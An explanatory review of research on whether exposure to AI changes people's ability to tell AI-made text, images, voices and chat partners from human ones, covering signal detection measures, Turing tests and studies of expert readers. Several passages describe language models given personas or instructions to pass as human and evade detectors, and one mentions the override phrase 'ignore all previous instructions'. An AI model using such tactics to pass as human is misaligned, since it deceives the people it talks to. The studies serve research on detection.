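# Does exposure to AI erode people's ability to tell it from humans?

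## What does it mean to tell AI from a human, and how is it measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, voices or video on request. Its output now circulates alongside human work, often without a label, and people regularly mistake one for the other. Interest in whether people can tell them apart goes back to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a person questions hidden partners by text and tries to work out which is the machine. Turing wanted to learn about machines, but much recent research examines the people doing the judging and how daily contact with AI affects their judgement.

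Exposure to AI could plausibly make people better or worse at telling it from humans. Someone who reads chatbot replies all week has many chances to learn their habits, and should then spot the same habits in a stranger's email. But those habits could also come to feel ordinary, since a chatbot's smooth tone stops standing out when much of what a person reads has it. Or people's skill may not change, and they may only grow more suspicious. Much depends on what "exposure" and "telling" mean, and researchers have used both words for several different things.

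### Kinds of exposure

The most obvious kind of exposure is using AI tools. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe knows that an AI wrote the reply, but seldom gets a human answer to the same request. Users may therefore learn a good deal about how one generator (the AI model that produced an item) sounds, but much less about how people differ from it.

Labelled exposure lets people compare AI and human items by telling them which is which. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute session with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, pointing out faults such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. The real images had compression and focus flaws, so that the analysts would not treat every flaw as proof of AI.

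In most people's feeds, AI items are unlabelled, and no one corrects wrong guesses afterwards. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) hypothesises that people remember the times they guessed right but don't notice the images that fooled them. If so, a person could see thousands of AI images and become more confident without getting better at identifying them.

People also see or hear warnings, such as news reports about deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) or a bank's notice about cloned voices. A warning may contain no examples, but it changes what people expect to encounter, which could alter their answers without teaching them any signs of AI.

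In ordinary life, these kinds of exposure overlap. A heavy chatbot user probably also reads more about AI and sees more unlabelled AI output, so a survey that links AI use to better detection cannot by itself show which kind of exposure is responsible.

### Kinds of result

Two rates summarize a person's answers on a test. The hit rate is the share of AI items that the person calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human items that the person calls AI. The criterion describes how readily the person answers "AI". Sensitivity describes how well the person tells the two kinds of item apart, regardless of that tendency.

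When people judge whether something is AI-made, they often lean towards answering "human". Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) did so, most of all with social media posts. But in *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) found almost no leaning either way among 973 American adults who judged silent videos of everyday scenes.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches performance, and Xue and colleagues measured it in three ways. Before the test, participants expected on average to classify 62% of the videos correctly, and they got 62.5% right. Their certainty about single videos averaged 64%, also close to their actual accuracy. But when asked to rank themselves among 100 American adults, they placed themselves almost 13 percentile points too high on average. Individual gaps between expected and actual scores had a standard deviation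 of 22 percentage points, so many large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average. Frequent users of generative AI tended to be more overconfident on all three measures, which is a reason not to treat a user's confidence as evidence of skill.

Wariness is a readiness to suspect AI and to check or withhold trust. It does not always go with accuracy. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people more familiar with fake news gave somewhat more suspicious ratings (a correlation of 0.20), but familiarity was barely related to accuracy (below 0.12). Both correlations are small, and familiarity with fake news is related to exposure to AI but not the same thing. Wariness also differs from the criterion, since a bank clerk may think a caller is probably human and still ring back on a known number.

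All of this concerns prompted detection, where someone has already raised the possibility of AI. Unprompted detection means noticing AI without that cue. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies, includes an experiment that suggests how large the difference may be. Participants who knew their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't been told. Only 21 women took part, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

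### Test formats and what chance means

The most common test presents one item at a time. Each of Xue and colleagues' participants saw 18 videos, nine of them AI-generated, and classified each one. On such a balanced set, blind guessing and answering "human" every time both score 50%. If only a tenth of the items were AI-generated, always answering "human" would score 90%. A safer definition of chance in this format is calling human items "AI" as often as AI items (a hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate).

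In a forced choice, the person sees one item from each source and has to say which is which. The chance of guessing correctly is one divided by the number of options, or 50% for two items and 33% for three (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). A general suspicion of AI cannot raise or lower the score, because the person must pick exactly one item. But the wording of the question can affect it. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,920 people a pair of answers to a question about a short story, one by a human and one by OpenAI's model GPT-5. Some had to find the AI's answer and others the human's. Participants looking for the AI's answer did clearly better, even though finding one answer identifies the other.

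In live conversation, people may have a slight ability to tell AI from humans, or none. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each participant a five-minute conversation with a single partner. Participants judged GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to be human 54% of the time, and real humans 67% of the time. In other words, they correctly identified the AI 46% of the time (the hit rate) and mistook humans for AI 33% of the time (the false-alarm rate). Guessing would have made these two rates equal, so participants had a slight ability to tell AI from humans, despite the paper's title. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test on students with the later GPT-4o, the students judged the AI to be human 77% of the time and humans 71%, and no longer showed that ability.

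Turing's three-party test is a live forced choice in which a judge chats with a human and an AI side by side, knowing that there is one of each, and then names the human. In the experiments described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. They were therefore right in only 27% of cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were noticing a difference between the partners but mistaking which one it marked as human.

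Some live tests also let people answer "not sure". Participants in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) could give this answer about a teammate, and the analysis counted it as neither "AI" nor "human". The measured sensitivity therefore depends partly on who was willing to give a definite answer.

### Sensitivity and criterion in numbers

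Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint sounds and lights, gives a way to separate skill from leaning. It assumes that every item leaves an impression of being more or less AI-like. AI items seem more AI-like on average, but both sorts vary, so their impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The person sets a cut-off somewhere along the scale and answers "AI" to everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas:

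d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means performance at chance. A positive c means a person tends to answer "human", and a negative c means they tend to answer "AI". For comparison, accuracy in Xue and colleagues' video test was 62.5% and the average d′ was 0.66.

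Suppose a reader judges 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, spends some months hearing about AI fakes, and then judges another 200.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 50% |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 50 + 70 = 120 | 70 + 50 = 120 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| z(hit rate) | 0 | +0.52 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.52 | 0 |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| c | +0.26 | −0.26 |

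The reader correctly identifies 20 more AI texts but also mistakes 20 more human texts for AI. The two bell curves are exactly as far apart as before. Only the cut-off has moved across the midpoint, so the reader now favors answering "AI" instead of "human". Where human texts far outnumber AI ones, the extra mistakes will outnumber the extra correct identifications.

Accuracy stays level here only because the cut-off ends up as far from the midpoint as it began. In other cases, a change in leaning alone changes accuracy. For example, a person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms scores 84% on a balanced test, while a person with 98% hits and 50% false alarms scores 74%, even though both have a d′ of about 2.

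Sensitivity also makes it possible to compare test formats. By Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion, someone with a d′ of 0.52 should get about 64% right when choosing between two items, four points more than the reader in the table scores on single texts with the same skill. Some published figures need adjusting before they can be compared. Zhao and colleagues report a d′ of 0.77 for people looking for GPT-5's answer and 0.27 for people looking for the human one, but they applied the single-item formula to choices between a first and a second text. This inflates d′ by a factor of √2, so 0.77 corresponds to roughly 0.54 in a test of single items. Their c measures a preference for the first or second position, not readiness to answer "AI".

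In this theory, d′ is independent of leaning only if both curves are normal and equally wide. If AI items vary more than human ones, d′ will change when the cut-off moves, and researchers can detect this from graded ratings but not from plain "AI" or "human" answers. A small change in d′ alongside a large change in c is therefore doubtful evidence of a change in skill. Rates of 0% and 100% are also a problem because their z values are infinite. Xue and colleagues used a standard correction, adding 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of AI items and of human items. Someone who catches all nine AI videos then counts as catching 95%. With so few items per person, individual d′ scores are rough estimates, and group averages are much more reliable.

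A low d′ can mean that the material has no cues left to find or that people overlook the cues it has. To find out which, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on twelve features of the texts, including punctuation and typing errors. The model separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, so the texts did contain cues, but most readers used them poorly.

### Why the share of AI caught is not enough

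If the study of the reader above had included only AI texts, it would have reported a rise from 50% to 70% in the share correctly identified as AI. It could not have shown whether the reader had improved, however many AI texts it used, because measuring false alarms requires human texts. If false alarms had stayed at 30%, d′ would have doubled to 1.05, a real improvement. If they had risen to 50%, as in the table, d′ would not have changed. If they had risen to 60%, d′ would have dropped to 0.27, and the reader would have become worse at telling AI from human texts despite catching more of the AI ones.

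Ramos's review reports that participants in an image experiment by Högemann and colleagues correctly identified 63.7% of AI-generated images, but not how often they mistook real photographs for AI. Their performance would be respectable if they rarely made that mistake, but no better than chance if they also called 63.7% of the real photographs AI. The review gives both rates for an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke, in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Their false-alarm rate was therefore 36% and their d′ about 0.53, which is modest but above chance.

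Training studies have the same problem. Kamali and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Counting only the AI faces would have overstated the benefit. In Kamali and colleagues' own experiment, d′ rose by 0.36, while c changed by −0.12, a shift too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence that training improved skill, at least for the 32 analysts tested right after the session.

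Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a dispute among fake news researchers about "inoculation", a training that shows people common manipulation tricks in advance. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that the training had made people more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false. Defenders of the training replied with data from 33 experiments, which they say show better discrimination. Both sides needed to know how participants had judged the true stories to make their case.

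## Are people getting worse, or are the machines getting better?

In most recent tests of prompted detection, people score between chance and about two-thirds correct. The widest collection of results is Ramos's review of studies published in 2025 and 2026. Ramos searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and got 22,541 records. Ramos screened them in order of relevance, stopped after 1,200 because the last hundred had contained nothing eligible, and kept 30 studies.

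Their results run from 28% to 100%, and both extremes come from tiny studies. Two expert poets scored 100% by recognising an AI-written poem. The 28% is the share of machine translations that 20 university language instructors correctly identified, so it may reflect a strong tendency to answer "human" as much as an inability to tell the two apart.

In 17 of the studies (2,285 participants), the researchers doubted that people could beat chance. In six (916 participants), they concluded that people could. In the other seven, they drew no explicit conclusion. The researchers' conclusions do not always match their data. One team wrote that people are "poorly equipped" to identify cloned voices, although its 294 listeners did clearly better than chance. Ramos therefore also calculated a margin of error for each of the 34 results (four studies supplied two each).

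| Medium | Results | Clearly above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text, including chat | 24 | 2 |

In the best voice result, 36 Korean listeners were right 75% of the time. In one image study, 250 adults scored 61% on faces. For text, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the source of 66% of short narratives, and the other clear success was the small chat experiment in which participants were forewarned.

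The table probably understates how well people can identify AI text. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of judges, and at least eleven of the text studies had 21 judges or fewer. For example, 17 readers of medical school applications were right 56% of the time. By Ramos's method, the margin for that result runs from about 34% to 76%, so the study was unlikely to show better-than-chance performance unless its readers were very good. Across the studies of application statements, academic manuscripts and essays, average accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%.

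Ramos did not combine the 30 studies into one overall figure because their materials, participants and measures differed too much. Some of the percentages are overall accuracy and others are only hit rates. The review also relied on a single database. Its conclusion that people generally do no better than chance is a little stronger than its numbers support. The numbers better fit a small ability to tell AI from human work in text and images, and a larger one in voices, though the voice result rests on only three studies.

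Much larger samples exist for images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of a Microsoft online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time and caught 63% of the AI images. They did somewhat better with faces (65%) than with landscapes (59%), according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). If about half the images were real, the overall figures imply a d′ of roughly 0.6, close to what Xue and colleagues found for videos.

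People do worst at telling AI from humans in live conversation, at least when the AI has good instructions. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The participants were 126 students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They judged four rounds of up to five minutes each and played the human partner in four more, and they never learned whether their verdicts were right.

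Some of the AI systems had instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others had only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could identify a weak imitation. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human.

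| AI partner | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers and 15-minute conversations. Judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 3.1 (a Meta model) 56% of the time when both models used the persona. They picked ELIZA 17% of the time.

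All these figures are for generators that were already getting old when the results appeared. Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 in the longer experiment because OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.5. People may well do worse against the newest systems.

### Exposure and quality rose together

People now encounter far more AI than they did two years ago. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year.

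Detection scores have fallen. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that American adults identify about 71% of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. The drop looks steeper in conversation. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of older language models in which judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

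Falling scores alone would not show that people are losing the ability to tell AI from humans. Scores would also fall if people stayed the same while generators improved, or even if people became better judges but generators improved faster. A news agency story in the Arizona Daily Star (2026) nevertheless presented research on AI-written short stories as a sign that people are "increasingly incapable" of telling AI from themselves.

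A grid with invented figures shows what is missing. Suppose researchers tested one group of people in 2023 and a similar group in 2026.

| | Images made in 2023 | Images made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in 2023 | 70% | not possible |
| People tested in 2026 | unknown | 54% |

Claims of decline usually compare the 70% with the 54%, but both the people and the images differ between those two cells. The unknown cell, for people in 2026 judging the old images, would separate the two causes. If they also score 70%, people's ability hasn't changed since 2023 and the new images are harder. If they score 60%, people have become worse. If they score 80%, people have improved, but the harder images have hidden the improvement.

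Das's two percentages could fit into this grid in two ways, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which is right. If the same adults judged both sets of images, the percentages make up the bottom row, and the 17-point gap comes from the images. If different people judged the early Midjourney images when these were new, the gap combines differences in the images and in the people. Even in the first case, finding out whether people have changed since the first Midjourney images appeared would also require a score from that time.

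Other experiments also show that changing the items can move scores this far with no change in people. The 104 adults in Högemann and colleagues' experiment had an overall hit rate of 63.7% but caught only 29% of the images from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, the persona instructions alone raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%, with the same model and pool of judges in both conditions.

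Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers choose the images. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50,000 people and found that accuracy varied with the kind of scene, the visible faults, the viewing time and whether a person had picked out the most convincing images. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* reports that people spotted the fakes much more easily when the team used images from the same prompts without picking the best ones. A researcher who used random images in one year and hand-picked ones three years later would therefore measure a decline in accuracy even if neither people nor generators had changed.

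A generator's release date is only a rough guide to how hard its images are to identify. In the Microsoft quiz, players most often misjudged images from generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one program learns to make images that a second program cannot tell from real ones. Players misjudged these images 55% of the time.

The choice of participants can have an equally large effect. In the five-minute tests, Llama 3.1 with the persona fooled 45% of student judges and 65% of Prolific workers, a wider gap than the one between Das's two sets of images. The students had an advantage because they were talking to fellow students and could ask about campus life or the latest slang. If one study tests students and a later one tests the general public, the difference between their scores may not reflect any change over time.

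### Cues that have gone and cues that readers miss

The most detailed evidence on why scores fall comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran their experiment first with answers from GPT-4 and then with answers from GPT-5. They call it a failure of encoding when a text no longer contains any cues to its origin, and a failure of readout when it contains cues that readers overlook.

Suppose a generator's answers have the same mix of lengths, spelling mistakes, punctuation and every other property as human answers. Nobody could then beat chance, however much they practised. Now suppose the generator never makes a spelling mistake and people often do, but readers pay no attention to spelling. They would score just as poorly, but telling them to look for spelling mistakes could raise their scores.

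To find out which kind of failure had occurred, Zhao and colleagues needed comparable human and AI answers. They used the Strange Stories test, a set of short scenes involving lies, irony or misunderstandings, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking or doing. They kept only fully correct answers, so that no one could identify the AI by its mistakes. This gave 119 pairs of human and GPT-4 answers and 120 pairs of human and GPT-5 answers. The human answers in the GPT-5 pairs came from new volunteers.

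There were 1,904 human judges for GPT-4 and 1,920 for GPT-5. Each judge saw one pair of answers, looked for either the AI's or the human's, and then explained their choice in writing.

The researchers then used the accuracy of their statistical model to measure how much usable information the texts contained. The model learned how much weight to give each of twelve features, including length and repetition, to tell which answer was human.

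Finally, Zhao and colleagues fitted a second model to the judges' choices, using the same twelve features. Its weights show which features were associated with the judges' answers. They compared the two sets of weights to see whether the judges relied on the features that actually separated the texts. They scored the match from −1 to 1, where 1 means the judges weighted the features ideally, 0 means no relation, and −1 means they read every useful feature the wrong way round.

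| | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's d′ when looking for the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People's d′ when looking for the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy of the statistical model | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| Match with useful cues, looking for the AI | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Match with useful cues, looking for the human | 0.70 | 0.35 |

These are the published d′ values, which are inflated, but equally so in both columns. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is well outside the margins of error in both tasks.

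The texts had lost some of their cues, and people were making poor use of the ones that remained. The statistical model's error rate rose from 1.7% to 7.5%, so GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones. But the model still sorted more than nine in ten pairs correctly, while people's d′ fell by almost half in one task and by three-quarters in the other.

GPT-5 did much better when Zhao and colleagues gave it the same pairs and the same question, with a d′ of 2.09 when looking for the AI's answer and 2.01 when looking for the human's. The highest value their method allows, with eight judgements per pair in each task, is about 2.56. GPT-5 was judging its own writing, which may have helped, but the result shows that a reader could find the difference without special training on these pairs.

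People seem to have done poorly mainly because they judged by length. GPT-4's answers were much longer than human ones, so judges were usually right to treat a long answer as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were hardly longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and lacked typing errors. Judges made little use of these differences and kept giving weight to length.

People's accuracy at spotting AI text can fall sharply even if they have lost no skill and are paying as much attention as before. Suppose a reader always picks the longer of two answers as the AI's. If the old model wrote the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs, the reader gets 80 right. If the new model does so in only 50, the same reader, using the same rule, gets 50 right.

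Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were using rules of thumb suited to earlier models. They support this by noting that frequent chatbot users no longer relied on length when looking for GPT-5's answer. If people learned the length rule from chatbots, they learned something true from exposure that later became misleading. Jones and Bergen saw a similar effect with ELIZA. Some judges took it for a person because it did not behave like the AI they knew, with one explaining, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

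The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 cannot prove that people's skill held steady, because its two halves used different judges and different human answers. Exposure to AI could have made the second group less attentive to style in general. This is less likely because those judges still gave weight to length, but a direct test would need them to judge the GPT-4 pairs as well.

Expecting people to match the statistical model would also be unfair, because the model learned from labeled pairs and could count every comma, while each person saw one pair and never found out which answer was which. However, the twelve features came from cues that judges had mentioned in their explanations, so the texts may differ in other ways that nobody measured.

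Readers can in principle learn to use cues they now miss. If a text has no cues, practice doesn't help, and they can only rely on outside information, such as a label or a check on the sender. Even when there are cues, learning them may help little in practice. Length went from the best cue to a nearly useless one in a single model generation, so readers would have to keep relearning. GPT-5 also had no instructions to pass as human in this experiment. Anyone who wants to deceive can ask a model for typing errors and loose punctuation, and the effect of the persona in Jones and Bergen's tests suggests how much such instructions can achieve.

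### How to isolate the effect of exposure

To find out whether people have changed, researchers would have to keep the test the same. Each year, they could give the same collection of AI and human items to a new group with the same mix of ages, education and backgrounds, none of whom had seen the items before. Any lasting change in d′ would then have to come from the people. A second batch, made each year with the latest generators, would show how much harder the task had become.

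In conversation tests, the researchers would need to keep the model and its instructions fixed. That is difficult with models that run only on a company's own computers, because the company can withdraw them, as happened with GPT-4.5. Llama 3.1 is easier to preserve because Meta lets anyone download it. The human partners would still vary from year to year, and their writing style might change.

A lower score on the fixed collection of old items could mean that people had moved on to more useful cues. A person who no longer checks for malformed hands, because new generators rarely draw them, might do worse on images from 2023 and better on images from 2026. Researchers would have to look at results from both batches and, ideally, at which cues people used.

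Even a clear change from one year to the next would not necessarily be an effect of exposure, because people also read news about deepfakes, receive warnings from banks and take lessons at school. A yearly test would have to record how much AI each participant had encountered and in what form. Better still, researchers could randomly assign people to more or less exposure, then test both groups on the same items.

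No published study appears to have run the yearly test in full, but a few come close. The market research firm Conjointly has surveyed American adults about real and AI images three times, in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. Its *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* reports that participants in the second round correctly identified 51% of the real photos and 48% of the AI images. They mistook the other 49% of real photos for AI, so they performed at chance. Accuracy on both kinds of image had fallen since 2023, more steeply for AI images.

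Better generators could explain both falls, including the one for real photos, even though a better generator does not alter a real photo. People who expect about half the pictures to be AI will tend to label about half of them that way, so when the fakes become harder to pick out, they mislabel more real photos as AI. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* describes the third round, which tested 301 adults with new images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the generator changed, the series cannot show how people would have scored on the same images in successive years.

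Jones and Bergen came closer, though that wasn't their aim. They tested ELIZA and Llama 3.1, with the same persona instructions for Llama, on two occasions, using judges from Prolific both times. Llama's success rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%, so the later judges were better at finding the human. If people's ability were eroding, those rates should have risen. However, the later judges had 15 minutes instead of five, which may have helped them, since people in the shorter tests did better against Llama when the conversation lasted longer. Each percentage also rests on only 73 to 151 games, too few to rule out luck for either change.

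## Do people who use AI often recognise it better?

A quick way to look for an effect of exposure is to compare people who use AI often with people who rarely use it. Both groups judge the same items at the same time, so improvements in AI generators cannot explain a difference between them. But the groups may have differed before either used AI.

In the larger studies, people who use AI often are slightly better at recognising it than other people, or no better. The main exception is a small group of writers and editors who work with AI text and recognised AI articles almost without error.

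### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these, the researchers had an AI model write a counterpart from the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length. The readers saw the articles in random order and without titles, so that they could not easily match the AI articles to the human ones. They explained each verdict in a paragraph and never learned whether they were right.

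All nine readers read a first batch of 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four either did not use AI or did not use it for writing. The other five often used it for writing work such as editing.

| | Four who did not write with AI | Five who did |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 57% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 52% | 3–4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

(The false-alarm rates in the paper's text and table differ by less than a percentage point.) These rates give a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group, which is close to guessing, and above 3 for the second. The four people in the first group were almost as confident as the five in the second.

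Only the five readers went on to the other four batches, each with 30 new human articles and 30 new AI ones. The second batch used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third, GPT-4o's articles went through an extra round of paraphrasing. The fourth used o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study. For the fifth, the researchers paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that someone using the guidebook would mistake for human writing. The table gives each reader's hit rate in per cent, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

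| | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| Reader 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| Reader 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Reader 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Reader 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
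| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

The majority vote of the five misjudged one article out of 300. Of the automatic detectors tested, only the commercial program Pangram was nearly as accurate.

### What the readers looked for

In their written explanations, the two groups often noticed the same features of a text but drew different conclusions. The four poor judges treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the five good ones knew which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The poor judges thought that people write more grammatically than AI does, but the human articles had more errors. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they misjudged many ordinary news articles.

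The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They looked for stock constructions such as "not only … but also", examples in groups of three, and cheerful conclusions. They also mentioned qualities that are harder to count, including how original an article was and whether its quotations sounded like different people.

No single reader used all the available cues. Only reader 1 noticed how often the AI articles included someone called Emily or Sarah, which happened in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Reader 4 paid attention to how an article flowed, and reader 5 to the quotations. These differences help explain why the vote did better than any individual. Vocabulary, the experts' favourite cue, sometimes misled them. They mentioned it in 31% of the explanations for their false alarms, typically because a human journalist had used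 a word like "delve".

Reader 2 relied more than the others on words that AI overuses. Claude overuses different words from ChatGPT, and in the Claude batch this reader, who had not used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles for AI. But experience with a particular model was not essential, since Readers 1, 3 and 4 had not used Claude either and still caught at least 97% of its articles.

Reader 3, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT every day, did very well on the first three batches but failed after that. The o1-pro articles contained contractions and colloquial phrases, which reader 3 took as signs of a human writer. None of this reader's explanations for the previous two batches mentioned formality, but two-thirds of those for o1-pro did. Reader 3 called almost all the disguised articles human, and so had no measurable ability to tell the two kinds apart. As with the length rule used by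 Zhao and colleagues' judges, a plausible cue became misleading with a new model, and reader 3, who got no feedback, had no way of finding out.

### How the researchers chose the five

The five frequent ChatGPT users were not a random sample of such users, though the paper's title suggests a general fact about them. Russell and colleagues began with five readers of varied backgrounds. One, who edited AI text every day, got almost everything right, and the other four are the poor judges in the first table. The researchers then looked for more people like the top scorer.

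The researchers recruited ten frequent AI users with professional backgrounds in writing or editing and experience of editing AI text. Each judged five articles that at most two of the original readers had got right. Five scored at least four out of five and went on to judge the rest of the first batch. Four of those reached 90% on the batch and joined the study.

The 93% hit rate on the first batch is therefore partly a result of the entry rule, since four of the five readers had to do well on those articles to be included. The later batches do not have this problem because the articles were new. They are good evidence that readers 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a skill that carries over to models they had not encountered, but they don't show where that skill came from. Russell and colleagues say they wanted to find the upper limit of human performance, and their method suits that aim.

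Six of the ten recruits failed the entry test despite having the right background. The test was short and deliberately hard, and a reader who usually gets 80% right would fail it about one time in four. Even so, if writing with AI reliably made people near-perfect judges, most of the ten should have passed.

Before this selection there were only the original five readers, and the best of them was the one who edited AI text. That would happen by chance one time in five even if skill were unrelated to that work. Frequency of use did not separate good judges from poor ones either. One of the four poor judges, who worked in finance and operations, used chatbots every day, while three of the five experts used them weekly.

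*Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper on education, draws broader conclusions from the study. It presents the study as showing that regular users are significantly better at identifying AI text, and argues that if people can be trained to do this, schools should treat it as a core skill. But Russell and colleagues did not test training, because the people they found could already identify AI text.

### Larger groups of ordinary users

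Zhao and colleagues ran much larger experiments and compared judges who said they used chatbots at least a few times a week with the rest. When the AI answers came from GPT-4, frequent users were no better at finding either the AI's answer or the human's. When the answers came from GPT-5, frequent users were better at finding the AI's answer but no better at finding the human's.

Frequent users' one advantage, in recognising GPT-5, fits the idea that people learn from use. Even occasional users could recognise GPT-4 by its length, so frequent use added little. With GPT-5, frequent users gave more appropriate weight to the punctuation and typing cues that other judges mostly missed.

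It is harder to explain why the advantage disappeared when the task was to find the human, since the choice was the same. Perhaps chatbot users learn what AI sounds like but apply that knowledge only when asked to look for AI. When asked to find a person, they may look for warmth or personality instead. If so, rewording the question is enough to remove the benefit of experience. Each judge made only one decision, so the results show how groups performed but not how skilled any individual was.

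In live conversation, researchers have not found that people who use AI often recognise it better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their paper on three-party tests, Jones and Bergen (2025) asked judges afterwards how often they used chatbots and how much they knew about language models. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, among students or among Prolific workers. These analyses were exploratory, and each judge gave only four verdicts, so the tests could easily have missed a modest advantage.

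Knowing how chatbots behave might not help people recognise one, because they may not think to test for that behaviour in a friendly chat. In the same conversations, judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either. In 61% of games, judges made small talk, asking about the other person's day or job.

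For images, the most direct evidence comes from *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025), in which 104 German-speaking adults viewed 25 photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. They identified 68% of the AI images but mistook 41% of the photographs for AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. The detailed results show that their accuracy across all 50 pictures was 63.7%, a figure that the paper's summary and Ramos's review both wrongly describe as the share of AI images identified.

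In the study by Högemann and colleagues, regular and occasional users of AI tools classified about 32 of the 50 images correctly. People who never used such tools classified 29.5 correctly, but there were only 14 of them. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, and for some images being harder than others, the researchers found no clear effect of AI use. Using AI may still give people a small advantage, but these results give little reason to believe in a large one.

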